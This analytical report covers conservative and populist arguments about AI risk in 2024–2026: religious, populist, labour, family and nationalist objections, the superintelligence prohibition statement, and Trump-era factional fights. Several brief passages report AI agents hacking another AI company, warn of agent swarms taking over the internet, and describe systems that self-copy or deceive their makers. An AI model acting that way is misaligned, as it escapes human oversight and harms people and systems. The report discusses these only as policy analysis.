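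Hawley gave the most prominent speech on AI, on 4 September. He began with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who looked for a plant that would let him live forever, and accused the "tech barons" of the same quest. In his prepared text, he asked whether America and its republic could survive that quest and answered no, which is a claim about a form of government. The specific dangers he named were mass unemployment, the theft of people's data, chatbots that had sexual conversations with children or encouraged suicide, and a new caste system under genetically improved rulers.

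Hawley said in the speech that only humans should drive cars and trucks, sign contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also said that people should be able to sue companies that use their data, that the government should inspect the most advanced AI systems, and that the moratorium the Senate had rejected should not be revived. *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from his office with excerpts from the speech, had a heading that warned that AI threatened "the Working Man", but neither the press release nor his proposals included a warning about extinction.

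Bannon spent part of his closing speech denouncing AI. He compared it to looking into "a bottomless pit" and said that nobody could describe the downside. He did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, to make decisions about AI for everyone else. The crowd applauded. The Daily Signal, however, summarised the speech as a call to cut economic ties with China and did not mention AI.

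Hawley went further in legislation than he had in his speech that month. On 29 September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, and developers would need approval before deploying them. Reason reported that the programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents including loss-of-control scenarios, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

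In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst writing in a personal capacity called the bill an exciting step towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The bill shows that Hawley was prepared to write loss of control into law a few weeks after giving a speech in which it hardly came up. It doesn't prove that he believes in extinction risk, since it also covers his usual concerns. He and Blumenthal had already proposed federal oversight in 2023, through a licensing system for advanced AI.

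### The October statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence that anyone could sign. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so.

This asked for more than the institute's March 2023 letter, which requested a six-month pause. But the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met, and it did not cover existing AI products or more specialised tools. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

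*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement of the launch, lists an unusually mixed group of signatories. The institute's website now dates the announcement to the following March. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. So did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Yuval Noah Harari. In 2021, Bannon had called Harari's book *Homo Deus* "absolutely brilliant" as a guide to what the transhumanists were up to.

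The institute presented Bannon and Beck as "leading media voices", and news agencies led their reports with them. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, that their support might reflect growing unease about AI among the populist right, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration. The letter had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of its launch, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter (2025), and later passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

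A person could sign the October 2025 statement without endorsing the claim that AI poses a risk of extinction. The statement doesn't mention extinction. The institute's announcement does, but at the end of a list of concerns that also includes economic displacement, lost freedoms, lost dignity, loss of control and national security, and a signatory could support the prohibition because of any of these. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was specifically about "the risk of extinction from AI", so everyone who signed it endorsed the claim that the risk is real.

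Russell mentioned extinction in his comment for the announcement. The institute published no comment from Bannon or Beck, and neither immediately responded when Reuters asked for one. Beck's 2024 commentary makes it quite likely that extinction was among his reasons for signing. There is no comparable statement from Bannon, and his other remarks that year suggest that he would have signed out of concern for religion, work and national sovereignty alone.

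Their signatures mark a change in what the two men wanted done. Beck had ruled out regulation in 2013, but now he was asking for a prohibition that only governments could enforce. Bannon had said in June that AI must be stopped, and in October he endorsed a specific policy. He also accepted a scientific consensus as one of the conditions for lifting the prohibition, after years of complaining that the media forced science down people's throats.

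The institute released its Bryson Gillette poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

A fuller summary of the poll results, in a comment beneath plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development", so people who rejected it did not necessarily want slower development. Some may have wanted it just as fast but with rules, and some may have had no opinion. The 64% is the relevant figure for the statement, and it is in line with what pollsters without a position on AI have found about caution in general. The poll covered the whole adult population, so it doesn't show whether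 Bannon's and Beck's own audiences agreed with them.

### Who said what

The table lists the statements in order, with the two from 2024 included for comparison.

| Who | When | What they said or did | Extinction warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker Carlson | April 2024 | Stop AI now if people believe it will "extinguish" or enslave humanity | In part: extinction only as a condition |
| Glenn Beck | May 2024 | Asked whether even a 1% chance of extinction was acceptable | Yes |
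| Steve Bannon | January 2025 | Attacked "oligarchs", visas and "techno-feudalism" | No |
| Joe Allen | April 2025 | Discussed transhumanism, AI in warfare and Stargate | No |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | 3 and 5 June 2025 | Defended states' rights, cited AI's unknown abilities and mentioned Skynet | No: a film reference at most |
| Steve Bannon | June 2025 | Called AI executives horsemen of the apocalypse and said AI "must be stopped" | No: a figure of speech, according to Allen |
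| Marsha Blackburn | June–July 2025 | Defended state laws on children's safety, privacy and deepfakes | No |
| Glenn Beck | July 2025 | Said Grok 4 brought superintelligence closer and compared people to ants | No: loss of control, by implication |
| Geoffrey Miller | September 2025 | Put the chance of extinction from superintelligence well above 50% | Yes |
| Josh Hawley | 4 September 2025 | Warned about jobs, liberty, children and transhumanism | No |
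| Steve Bannon | September 2025 | Called AI "a bottomless pit" with a downside nobody can describe | No: no outcome named |
| Josh Hawley | 29 September 2025 | Introduced a bill to test AI systems for several risks | No: loss of control, among other risks |
| Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck | 22 October 2025 | Signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence | No: the text does not mention extinction |

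## The reasons conservatives gave

In 2025 Bannon and Hawley wanted the government to halt or restrain AI, mostly for reasons that predate computers. They argued that people should not try to become gods, that a few rich men should not govern a republic, and that families depend on work. They also wanted to protect children from technology companies and keep decisions about the country's future in American hands. Neither based his case on a claim that AI would kill everyone, and most of their reasons would still apply to an AI system that did exactly what its owners told it.

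### A false god

The religious argument begins with human nature. At the National Conservatism conference, Hawley told his audience that "we are creatures, not deities" and that human dignity is "bound up with our frailty". On this view, a project to abolish death and bodily limits rejects human life rather than improving it.

The argument also requires evidence that AI's builders have taken on such a project. Most people don't think of a chatbot as a bid for immortality, so conservative writers rely heavily on what technologists have said. A 2023 essay in the conservative magazine Chronicles cites Max More, a leading transhumanist who once published an essay called "In Praise of the Devil", and Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who expects people to end up as something like bacteria beside superintelligent beings. In *The Rise of Technopaganism*, Stonestreet and Sunshine respond to the investor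 Bryan Johnson, who said that "we are creating God" in the form of superintelligence.

These quotations show that some technologists talk this way, but they are poor evidence about the thousands of engineers who don't. Allen seems to accept the difference, writing in *Dark Aeon* (2023) of "good people constructing a digital abomination".

The last premise is that putting a manufactured thing in God's place is idolatry, which is wrong regardless of its consequences. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, explains this with the biblical image of a man who burns one piece of wood for warmth and bows down to another. The wood is the same, and only its use differs. Many Christians who make this argument therefore do not object to AI as a tool. The Patriot Post's *The Next Temptation* (2026), for example, calls AI a tool for good or evil and treats transhumanism as the greater issue for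 the church.

Allen made a similar argument in March 2026 to several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose pastor is a longtime ally of Trump. Gold reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* that Allen objected to treating AI as a god that knows better than people what is good and true. He said the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". One of his slides showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of the Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in the AI field use to symbolize how little anyone understands what happens inside an AI model.

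In this argument, human extinction could be a result that some engineers intend, rather than an accident caused by losing control of AI. Chronicles distinguishes transhumanists, who want to upgrade people, from "posthumanists", who want artificial "mind children" to displace their human parents entirely. It also repeats Elon Musk's claim that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks it "speciesist" to favour humans over digital life.

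Bannon uses the most dramatic religious language. "We are summoning the demon," he said in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, a magazine essay by Jon Stokes, who runs the technical side of an AI start-up. Stokes thinks Bannon is describing the same threat as Yudkowsky and Soares, who are atheists, but that seems only partly right. Bannon did say that the process "can't be reversed", which is close to a warning about loss of control. But he said it was wrong because man was taking over the work of the Holy Spirit, an objection that could apply even to a perfectly obedient AI system.

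Rachel Bovard, the conference organiser who rejected "transhuman conservatism", told Stokes that chatbots might be "portals" for evil. She said materialists in Silicon Valley cannot see this because they don't believe there is anything on the other side. Stokes, a Christian who doubts that superintelligence is possible, compares talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

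Other believers reject part of the argument. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, says that technologists and some of their Christian critics wrongly place people and machines on one scale of intelligence. If human dignity comes from being made in God's image, a cleverer machine cannot take it away. This answers the fear of being outclassed, but not the fear that a machine could kill people. The American Conservative published a more political objection, that transhumanism is a "fringe notion" and mainly useful to Hawley and others as an enemy. The Chronicles essay partly answers this objection by arguing that a powerful group can change the world while pursuing a fantasy.

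### Rule by a few

The populist argument is that a free people should decide on large changes to the way it lives, and that AI may be the largest such change in history, yet a few companies are making it without the public's consent. In his conversation with Stokes, Bannon asked who would run the deal, the "tech bros" or the American people.

Hawley also argued that people had been losing their say because every major product of the past twenty years, from smartphones to social media, had transferred power "from us to them". He expected AI to entrench the people who already had the most power. He also thought that contempt for ordinary people had been part of transhumanism from the start. As evidence, he quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Huxley may only have meant that few people yet understood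 evolution, but Hawley also quoted him as preferring the "quality of people" to "mere quantity", which is better evidence of contempt.

Bannon gave economic reasons in *Steve Bannon*, Becker's interview of 3 October 2025. He said that three or four companies were pushing towards artificial general intelligence "with no controls at all". He blamed the Obama administration for letting technology firms become monopolies, and he wanted the government to break them up. He also said that merging private and state power was the Chinese Communist Party's model, and that American elites had copied it.

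Someone who mainly fears loss of control might not welcome that remedy, because thirty competing laboratories would be harder to watch than three, and each would have a reason to hurry. Bannon's diagnosis is also in tension with his comment in the same interview that much of the rise in technology shares was an "AI fantasy" and a bubble. Investors can overpay for a technology that is still dangerous, but a company is less likely to rule the world if what it sells is a fantasy.

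### Work

Hawley's argument about workers was also partly religious. He believed that a job is more than a source of income because God gave Adam and Eve work to do. He argued that a man without work cannot support a wife and children or be independent, and so is not free. Hawley predicted that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers and even more other drivers out of work, and that factory and service jobs would follow. He didn't believe the promise of replacement jobs, and asked whether they would consist of "sweeping floors at a data center". He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans and have companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine.

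In a speech at the same conference, Geoffrey Miller explained why retraining might not help. Artificial general intelligence, by definition, can learn any job a person can. If the economy creates new jobs, AI systems will learn them before people do. Miller expected AI companies to offer taxes and universal payments instead of wages, which he estimated would cost $20 trillion a year, and he asked how many generations the companies would keep paying. He also thought that living on these payments would destroy the dignity of work and make every family dependent on the state.

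Miller's question about who would keep paying is stronger than his complaint about dependence, and some people in the industry share the concern. Blaze Media quotes Dario Amodei as saying that democracy relies on the leverage ordinary people have from creating economic value. A population that contributes nothing may have trouble defending its income, even if the payments are generous at first.

The speakers disagreed about whose jobs AI would eliminate. In early 2025 Bannon told The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, that the losses would fall on people in their twenties with entry-level administrative and technical jobs, not on blue-collar workers. He may have chosen that group because he was talking to Harvard students.

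Stokes thinks the executives exaggerate. When Amodei says AI could replace a large share of workers, he is also telling investors how big Anthropic's market might become. Stokes attributes many of the layoffs blamed on AI to earlier overhiring. Yet Stokes's own start-up has stopped hiring software developers below principal engineer, because AI coding tools do the work of junior teams. That is weak evidence about the whole economy, but it comes from someone who otherwise argues the opposite.

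### Children and families

The argument about children needs the fewest assumptions. Children cannot protect themselves against products designed to hold their attention, and companies have released such products anyway. Hawley cited internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Allen told the congregation in Dallas that AI preys on children behind the innocence of a screen. Hawley proposed technical standards for chatbots that deal with minors, and possibly age checks.

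Because these harms have already happened, the evidence for them is better than for anything else in the conservative case. But the remedies are narrow, since a company could check every user's age and comply with every standard for minors while continuing to build superintelligence.

Miller argued more broadly that AI would harm families. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that trained them, which he described as leftist, secular and globalist. He also said AI companions would be so attentive that young people would stop finding each other attractive, and marriage would decline. But he advises a start-up that uses AI to find people a spouse, and he defended it on the ground that the system is built for one task.

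Bannon's main concern about children was genetic and technological enhancement. He told the Salient that at least a third of the population would accept brain chips or edited genes if these helped their children get into Harvard. The children of parents who objected on religious grounds would then fall behind. As more families accepted enhancement, refusing it would set a child back so far that parents would hardly have a choice. In October he repeated that believers would be at "a distinct disadvantage".

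This resembles the race between AI companies, in which a firm may keep going mainly because it would lose if it stopped alone. But Bannon's version depends more on gene editing and brain implants than on AI. He treats these technologies, along with robotics, quantum computing and advanced chips, as one movement toward an "enhanced" human being.

### The nation

Nationalists distrust AI companies because, in their view, the companies don't belong to the nation. Bannon told Becker that technology executives "do not believe in the nation-state" and prefer worldwide networks with themselves at the centre. Miller applied the argument against immigration to AI. He said the administration wanted strong borders against foreigners but was ignoring its "digital borders". Superintelligent systems, he said, would multiply from a few to billions, would not assimilate and would take Americans' jobs.

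The usual nationalist reply is that China will build superintelligence if America does not. Bannon told the Salient that technology companies used this threat to demand a $500 billion bailout and protection from antitrust law. That is a reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show that China is harmless. Bannon himself warned in October of a Chinese plan to dominate AI, robotics and biotechnology.

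Miller argued that America and China were "racing off a cliff" because whichever country built a superintelligence would lose power to it. Once both governments understood this, he said, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban.

This answer relies on the loss-of-control argument. If people could control a superintelligence, an American one would be an enormous advantage over China, and a nationalist would have good reason to want it. Bovard does not rely on that argument. In her speech, she rejected transhumanism but still wanted America to stay ahead of its "foreign adversaries" in AI.

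### Where the arguments agree

The table compares the conservative arguments with the loss-of-control argument.

| Argument | What goes wrong | Does it still apply if people keep control of AI? | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI pursues goals of its own and nobody can stop it | No | Halt superintelligence until it is safe |
| False god | People worship a machine or try to become gods | Yes | Refuse it, and keep AI as a tool |
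| Rule by a few | Company owners govern everyone else | Yes, and more strongly | Break up companies, inspect their systems |
| Work | People lose their livelihoods and independence | Yes, and more strongly | Reserve jobs for humans |
| Children and families | Machines exploit children and replace relationships | Yes | Standards and age checks |
| Nation | Companies or machines displace the nation | Partly: control makes it harder to answer the point about China | Keep decisions national, or agree a ban |

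All of these arguments can support restraint, and several can support a halt to superintelligence, but they differ on who ends up in charge. In the populist argument, a few billionaires rule through machines that obey them, while in the loss-of-control argument, the billionaires lose power along with everyone else. Better methods for controlling AI would therefore reduce the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe but worsen the one Hawley describes, because an obedient system is better at doing work and more useful for exercising power.

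Some conservatives combine religious or populist objections to AI with a fear of losing control of it. Miller does, and told the conference that nobody understands how current AI models really work or how to align them with human interests. Allen's *Dark Aeon* also considers that AI might escape human control and threaten human existence, according to Shortform's *Dark Aeon Summary*. A believer can add this worry to the religious or populist case without contradiction, but an atheist who fears loss of control cannot easily adopt the premise that AI offends God.

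### A machine proven safe

Suppose researchers prove that an AI system will never escape control or kill anyone. It does nearly all paid work better than people do, everyone receives a comfortable income, and millions turn to it instead of God.

Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main objection to superintelligence if it could be controlled. Truthdig's hostile essay *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says they would consider it a catastrophe never to build a controllable one, because they hope it will bring about a utopia. The essay infers this from their wider outlook, so it may overstate their position. It also argues that such a utopia would almost certainly end the human species, a conclusion that may resemble Allen's.

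Hawley would still object, because the machine would take the work that he thinks makes a man free, and an income would not give that back. Bannon would ask who owned the machine, and would probably call it blasphemous even if the answer satisfied him. Allen would object to the worship. Bovard told Stokes that she welcomes AI as a supplement to human activity but not as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft, and this machine would replace nearly all of these. Miller devoted most of his speech to a future much like this one, and said it would ruin everything his audience cared about.

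Conservatives would not all agree, though. In *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, Rasley wrote in September 2026 that he would be much less sceptical of AI development if some model held the Bible, the Ten Commandments and the US Constitution among its highest values. He objects to the values of today's models and their makers. A safe machine that taught scripture might satisfy Rasley, but Allen would probably regard it as a more tempting idol.

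The October 2025 statement that Bannon and Beck signed sides with neither camp. A superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would meet the statement's first condition, leaving only the second, public support. People who signed for religious reasons would then have to campaign against some of their fellow signatories. As long as nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe, the two camps can ask for the same policy without settling their disagreement.

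### Why the warnings came in 2025

One explanation is that AI improved too quickly for people to ignore. Writing about the September 2025 conference, The Daily Signal said the age of AI had "seemingly arrived overnight". Beck was alarmed by a new model, Grok 4, and Hawley quoted an executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Before his Dallas speech, Allen told CNN, "I sound less crazy now".

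But conservatives had published most of these arguments before 2025, so that year's progress cannot have produced them. Mind Matters (2022) quotes an article in which Allen said that a "techno-religion" had ensnared the elite. *Dark Aeon* appeared in 2023 with a foreword by Bannon, and that September Allen discussed transhumanism as an object of worship in Blaze Media's *There's an insidious movement sweeping across the globe* (2023). The Chronicles essay from the same year describes companies racing to create a digital God. Faster progress better explains why more people listened.

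Another possible reason is hostility to Musk and Silicon Valley. The Chronicles essay warned conservatives in 2023 that embracing Musk would be a deal with the "digital devil". Livingston writes in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* that Bannon was using the term "techno-feudalism" by July 2024, and thinks he took it from a book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Bannon quarrelled with Musk over visas that winter. Stokes believes that populists raise water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires. He notes that Bannon readily tells reporters about data centres draining aquifers, although Stokes estimates that they use a fraction of one per cent of the country's fresh water. Stokes has an AI business to defend, but the water example does suggest that Bannon opposed the billionaires before he had settled on all of his complaints about them.

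The evidence from January 2025 fits this explanation less well. Bannon told Inskeep that the billionaires were at Trump's inauguration because Trump had broken them, and that he was displaying them as trophies. If Bannon thought his side had beaten Silicon Valley, he had less reason to warn about it. A dispute over visas also doesn't explain why anyone would want to prohibit superintelligence. Bannon's dislike of the companies probably made him willing to believe the worst of AI, but something else made the issue urgent to him.

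The fight over preemption best matches the timing of the warnings. Bannon called for AI to "be stopped" in June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium on state laws, and Hawley was still celebrating its defeat in September. The moratorium gave conservatives a specific measure, backed by the technology companies, that they could oppose in defence of states' rights and children. The preemption fight explains the behaviour of politicians such as Greene and Blackburn better than that of Bannon and Allen, who had been attacking transhumanism for years.

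There is also clear evidence that the AI safety movement deliberately reached out to conservatives. Miller wrote after the conference that most AI safety campaigners leaned left and were ignoring potential allies while Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress. He tried to start from what conservatives already believed. Allen interviewed Miller for "War Room", as he had recently interviewed Nate Soares. In October, the Future of Life Institute obtained the signatures of Bannon and Beck.

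A reader who shared Miller's concern about AI complained that it was disrespectful for Miller to speak as though he feared atheism and genetic engineering if he did not. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but opposed the wholesale replacement of humanity by machines. He seems to have meant what he said about the danger, while choosing which of his opinions to mention.

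The dates limit how much outreach can explain. Allen had been writing about transhumanism for years before he interviewed Soares, and Bannon demanded a stop to AI about three months before Miller's speech. On 3 October, less than three weeks before the institute published his signature, Bannon gave Becker his reasons at length, citing monopolies, jobs, enhanced children and the mockery of God, but not extinction. Outreach therefore does little to explain his hostility to AI, but it is a good explanation for the policy he endorsed, since the institute wrote the text and brought it to the signatories.

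It also failed to win over much of the right. In a conservative magazine, Stokes called effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety, "cultlike" and "anti-democratic". Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reported that the White House had begun to blame the movement for scepticism about AI. Miller had told the conference that the AI industry was "aggressively globalist". A year later Bolt (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI*, used "globalist" to describe the people Amodei wanted to oversee the industry.

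## Disagreement on the right and in the Trump administration

President Trump sided with the pro-acceleration right in 2026, and by early December the populist right had not won the compulsory checks on AI it had asked him for. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Over the next ten weeks he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, set up a task force and said he didn't mind guardrails. Vice President JD Vance used much of the populists' language but did not adopt their policy.

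### The case for building quickly

Marc Andreessen expects AI to raise productivity, wages and employment throughout the economy. If he is right, slowing AI down would also harm people, because some patients would die waiting for delayed medicines. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, appeals to American history instead. "We have Kitty Hawk, we have 747s, we built the railroads," he said in a debate that Smith (2026) described in *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

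The argument from lost lives gets weaker as the risk of extinction gets larger. Suppose AI would bring medical advances that save a million lives a year, so that a million people would die because of a one-year delay. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Andreessen puts that chance at zero, so he sees a delay as pure loss. Someone who shares Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% would only have to believe that the extra year reduces the risk very slightly to think the delay worthwhile.

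Populists object to who makes the decisions about AI and who benefits from it, so their argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Joe Allen told Lonsdale that people like him were "subject to the decisions made by billionaires, and we were not consulted". Faster growth would not satisfy Josh Hawley if it put people out of work.

The pro-acceleration right also argues that American restraint would help China. If American law stopped American companies while Chinese companies continued, a rival government could end up with the most capable systems. In 2023, Andreessen called this the greatest risk of all. Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Wynton Hall of the conservative site Breitbart News called his book *Code Red: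 The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI*. The subtitle implies that somebody will control AI, which people who warn about loss of control deny.

Geoffrey Miller answered that whichever country built a superintelligence would lose power to it. Other populists reply that AI companies are poor guardians of the national interest. The China argument is much stronger against a halt than against a safety test. A six-week test delays an American company by six weeks, which is decisive only if its lead over Chinese competitors is about that short.

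The American right has long distrusted regulators, and Andreessen applied that distrust to AI in his 2023 essay. He warned that once a system for restricting the worst AI output exists, officials and activists will demand that it restrict more and more speech. Conservatives who believe that social media companies censored them at the government's request have a reason to take his warning seriously.

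The populists reply that Americans already accept government approval for other dangerous machines. Lonsdale's own examples support them. The Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk without a licence, but federal officials had to certify the 747 before airlines could carry passengers on it. Officials can also intervene in AI without legislation. ABC News mentioned that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and people who distrust officials might prefer written rules to such decisions.

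Lastly, members of the pro-acceleration right say that safety rules serve the companies that ask for them. Andreessen compared the AI debate to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks the sincere campaigners in AI are the Baptists and some chief executives are the bootleggers. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on X in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

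The mechanism is plausible because testing and paperwork cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so a company with billions of dollars can afford rules that would ruin a start-up. Licensing is even harder for a model that anyone can download and alter. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings of September 2026 were a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks also spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

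Trump's version of the charge contradicts that of Sacks, who suspects the executives because they would profit from regulation. Trump suspects them because regulation would ruin them, and he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule might do either, depending on how strict it is, but it is unlikely to do both to the same company. Trump also did not mention that the executives might believe what they say.

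Populists agree with Sacks that AI executives are self-interested, and conclude that the government should supervise them. They also aim their proposals at the most powerful systems, which few start-ups can afford to build.

### The factions in January 2026

On 19 January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, The Daily Signal's White House correspondent, told Steve Bannon's audience that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. Perrotta (2026) summarised the interview in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*.

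| Coalition | What it wants or fears |
|---|---|
| Tech accelerationists, led by Andreessen | Faster AI development |
| Populists | Fear that AI will replace workers; want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing |
| National security | Fears Chinese influence in AI |
| Pro-family | Fears suicides linked to chatbots, the manipulation of children and deepfake pornography |

The last three were probably less united against the accelerationists than Mitchell described. Someone who fears Chinese influence may want tight controls on chip exports and still want American companies to build as fast as they can.

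None of the four coalitions, as Mitchell described them, was mainly concerned about extinction. Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious" he had seen in Washington. Mitchell expected more people to notice the dispute as AI replaced workers, and she thought the whole country would sympathise with the argument about children.

### The letter of May 2026

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, signed a letter to him asking the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which first reported the letter, the signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems.

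The signatories compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and named three dangers: help with designing biological weapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. The passages Axios quoted are more about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control, and they don't mention extinction. The signatories also attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and flattered Trump by calling their proposal the kind of strong leadership he had always shown.

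Bannon said that the letter "takes us next level", but in one respect its demand was weaker than one he had already endorsed. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, whereas the letter would let companies develop any model and would stop them only at the point of release. This would be a serious gap if the loss-of-control argument is right, because a system that can copy itself or deceive its makers may be dangerous before release. But the letter's demand was more practical, because officials could start to carry it out without waiting for scientists to agree, and Hawley's Senate bill of September 2025 already contained a similar approval requirement.

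According to Axios, the prevailing view inside the White House was the opposite, that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and overriding most state AI laws. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. However, the White House was considering several ways to strengthen its oversight of new models, and in June Trump issued his fullest executive order on AI so far. Because the White House was already considering stronger oversight, the order's timing is weak evidence that the letter influenced it. In September ABC News still described Trump as refusing to regulate.

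### Humans First and the Dallas debate

Humans First, a conservative group whose slogan begins "technology should serve humans", organised the letter. Its chair, Kremer, is a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years. She helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so Trump's allies would struggle to dismiss her as a liberal. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) quotes her on the technology industry: "All they care about is power and control and money."

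The group's public campaign has concentrated on data centres. In June it was planning rallies against them in five states, in "the spirit of the Tea Party", and in September it planned a "Data Center Revolt bus tour" starting in Dallas. Data centres are a much easier target than superintelligence because they have a physical location, need local permission, and may already face objections from neighbours. The campaign may be a poor measure of how many of its supporters fear extinction, because people can also join a rally out of concern about their electricity bills.

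Allen debated Lonsdale in Dallas on the evening of 9 September, as Trump prepared to address the Republican midterm convention across town. The event, called Forum, was held so that the new American right could argue about the issues dividing it. Allen, by then the former transhumanism editor of "War Room", called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". "They've already broken out and invaded other companies," he said. "These immigrants are out of control."

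He was probably referring to an attack in July, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The immigration comparison, which Miller had used a year earlier, presents loss of control as something a nationalist audience already fears. Allen said "We don't buy the sales pitch anymore," but he did not go as far as warning of extinction. He also talked about children, AI tutors and synthetic relationships.

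Lonsdale compared the complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and suggested that "psyops from China" were behind them. Allen answered that this claim rested partly on a report about 200 little-seen accounts on X. Most Americans already favoured a pause in April 2023, and 200 obscure accounts cannot explain much of that support, although Chinese accounts may well be spreading hostility to AI. Lonsdale pressed his case about growth, while Allen attacked him over Palantir's surveillance technology and his support for Ukraine.

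Smith, the editor-in-chief of Semafor, thought that Allen dominated the debate and that Lonsdale seemed surprised to be on the defensive. This was one journalist's judgement of one evening, in front of what he called a hard-right crowd, so it is better evidence of how well Allen's arguments suit such an audience than of what Republicans in general think. Other speakers at Forum also disagreed with Allen. The political writer Curtis Yarvin said that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply".

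Allen said that the only solution was for "big daddy gummint" to intervene, a remedy at odds with the Tea Party's opposition to big government. With the joke, he acknowledged a difficulty for the populist right, which distrusts the government but wants it to restrain technology companies because it trusts them even less.

### Trump from September to November

Several warnings from the industry preceded Trump's outburst in September. On 9 September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Three days later its head, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself.

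Trump's first response was fairly mild. On 13 September he played down the risks and rejected a slowdown, but said guardrails could be added, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026). The next day he posted repeatedly on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He compared the warnings to climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

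Trump also mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The loss-of-control argument doesn't require marching robots, and Amodei had described software that spreads through computer networks. In the same series of posts, Trump said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company can be dangerous enough for the government to restrain.

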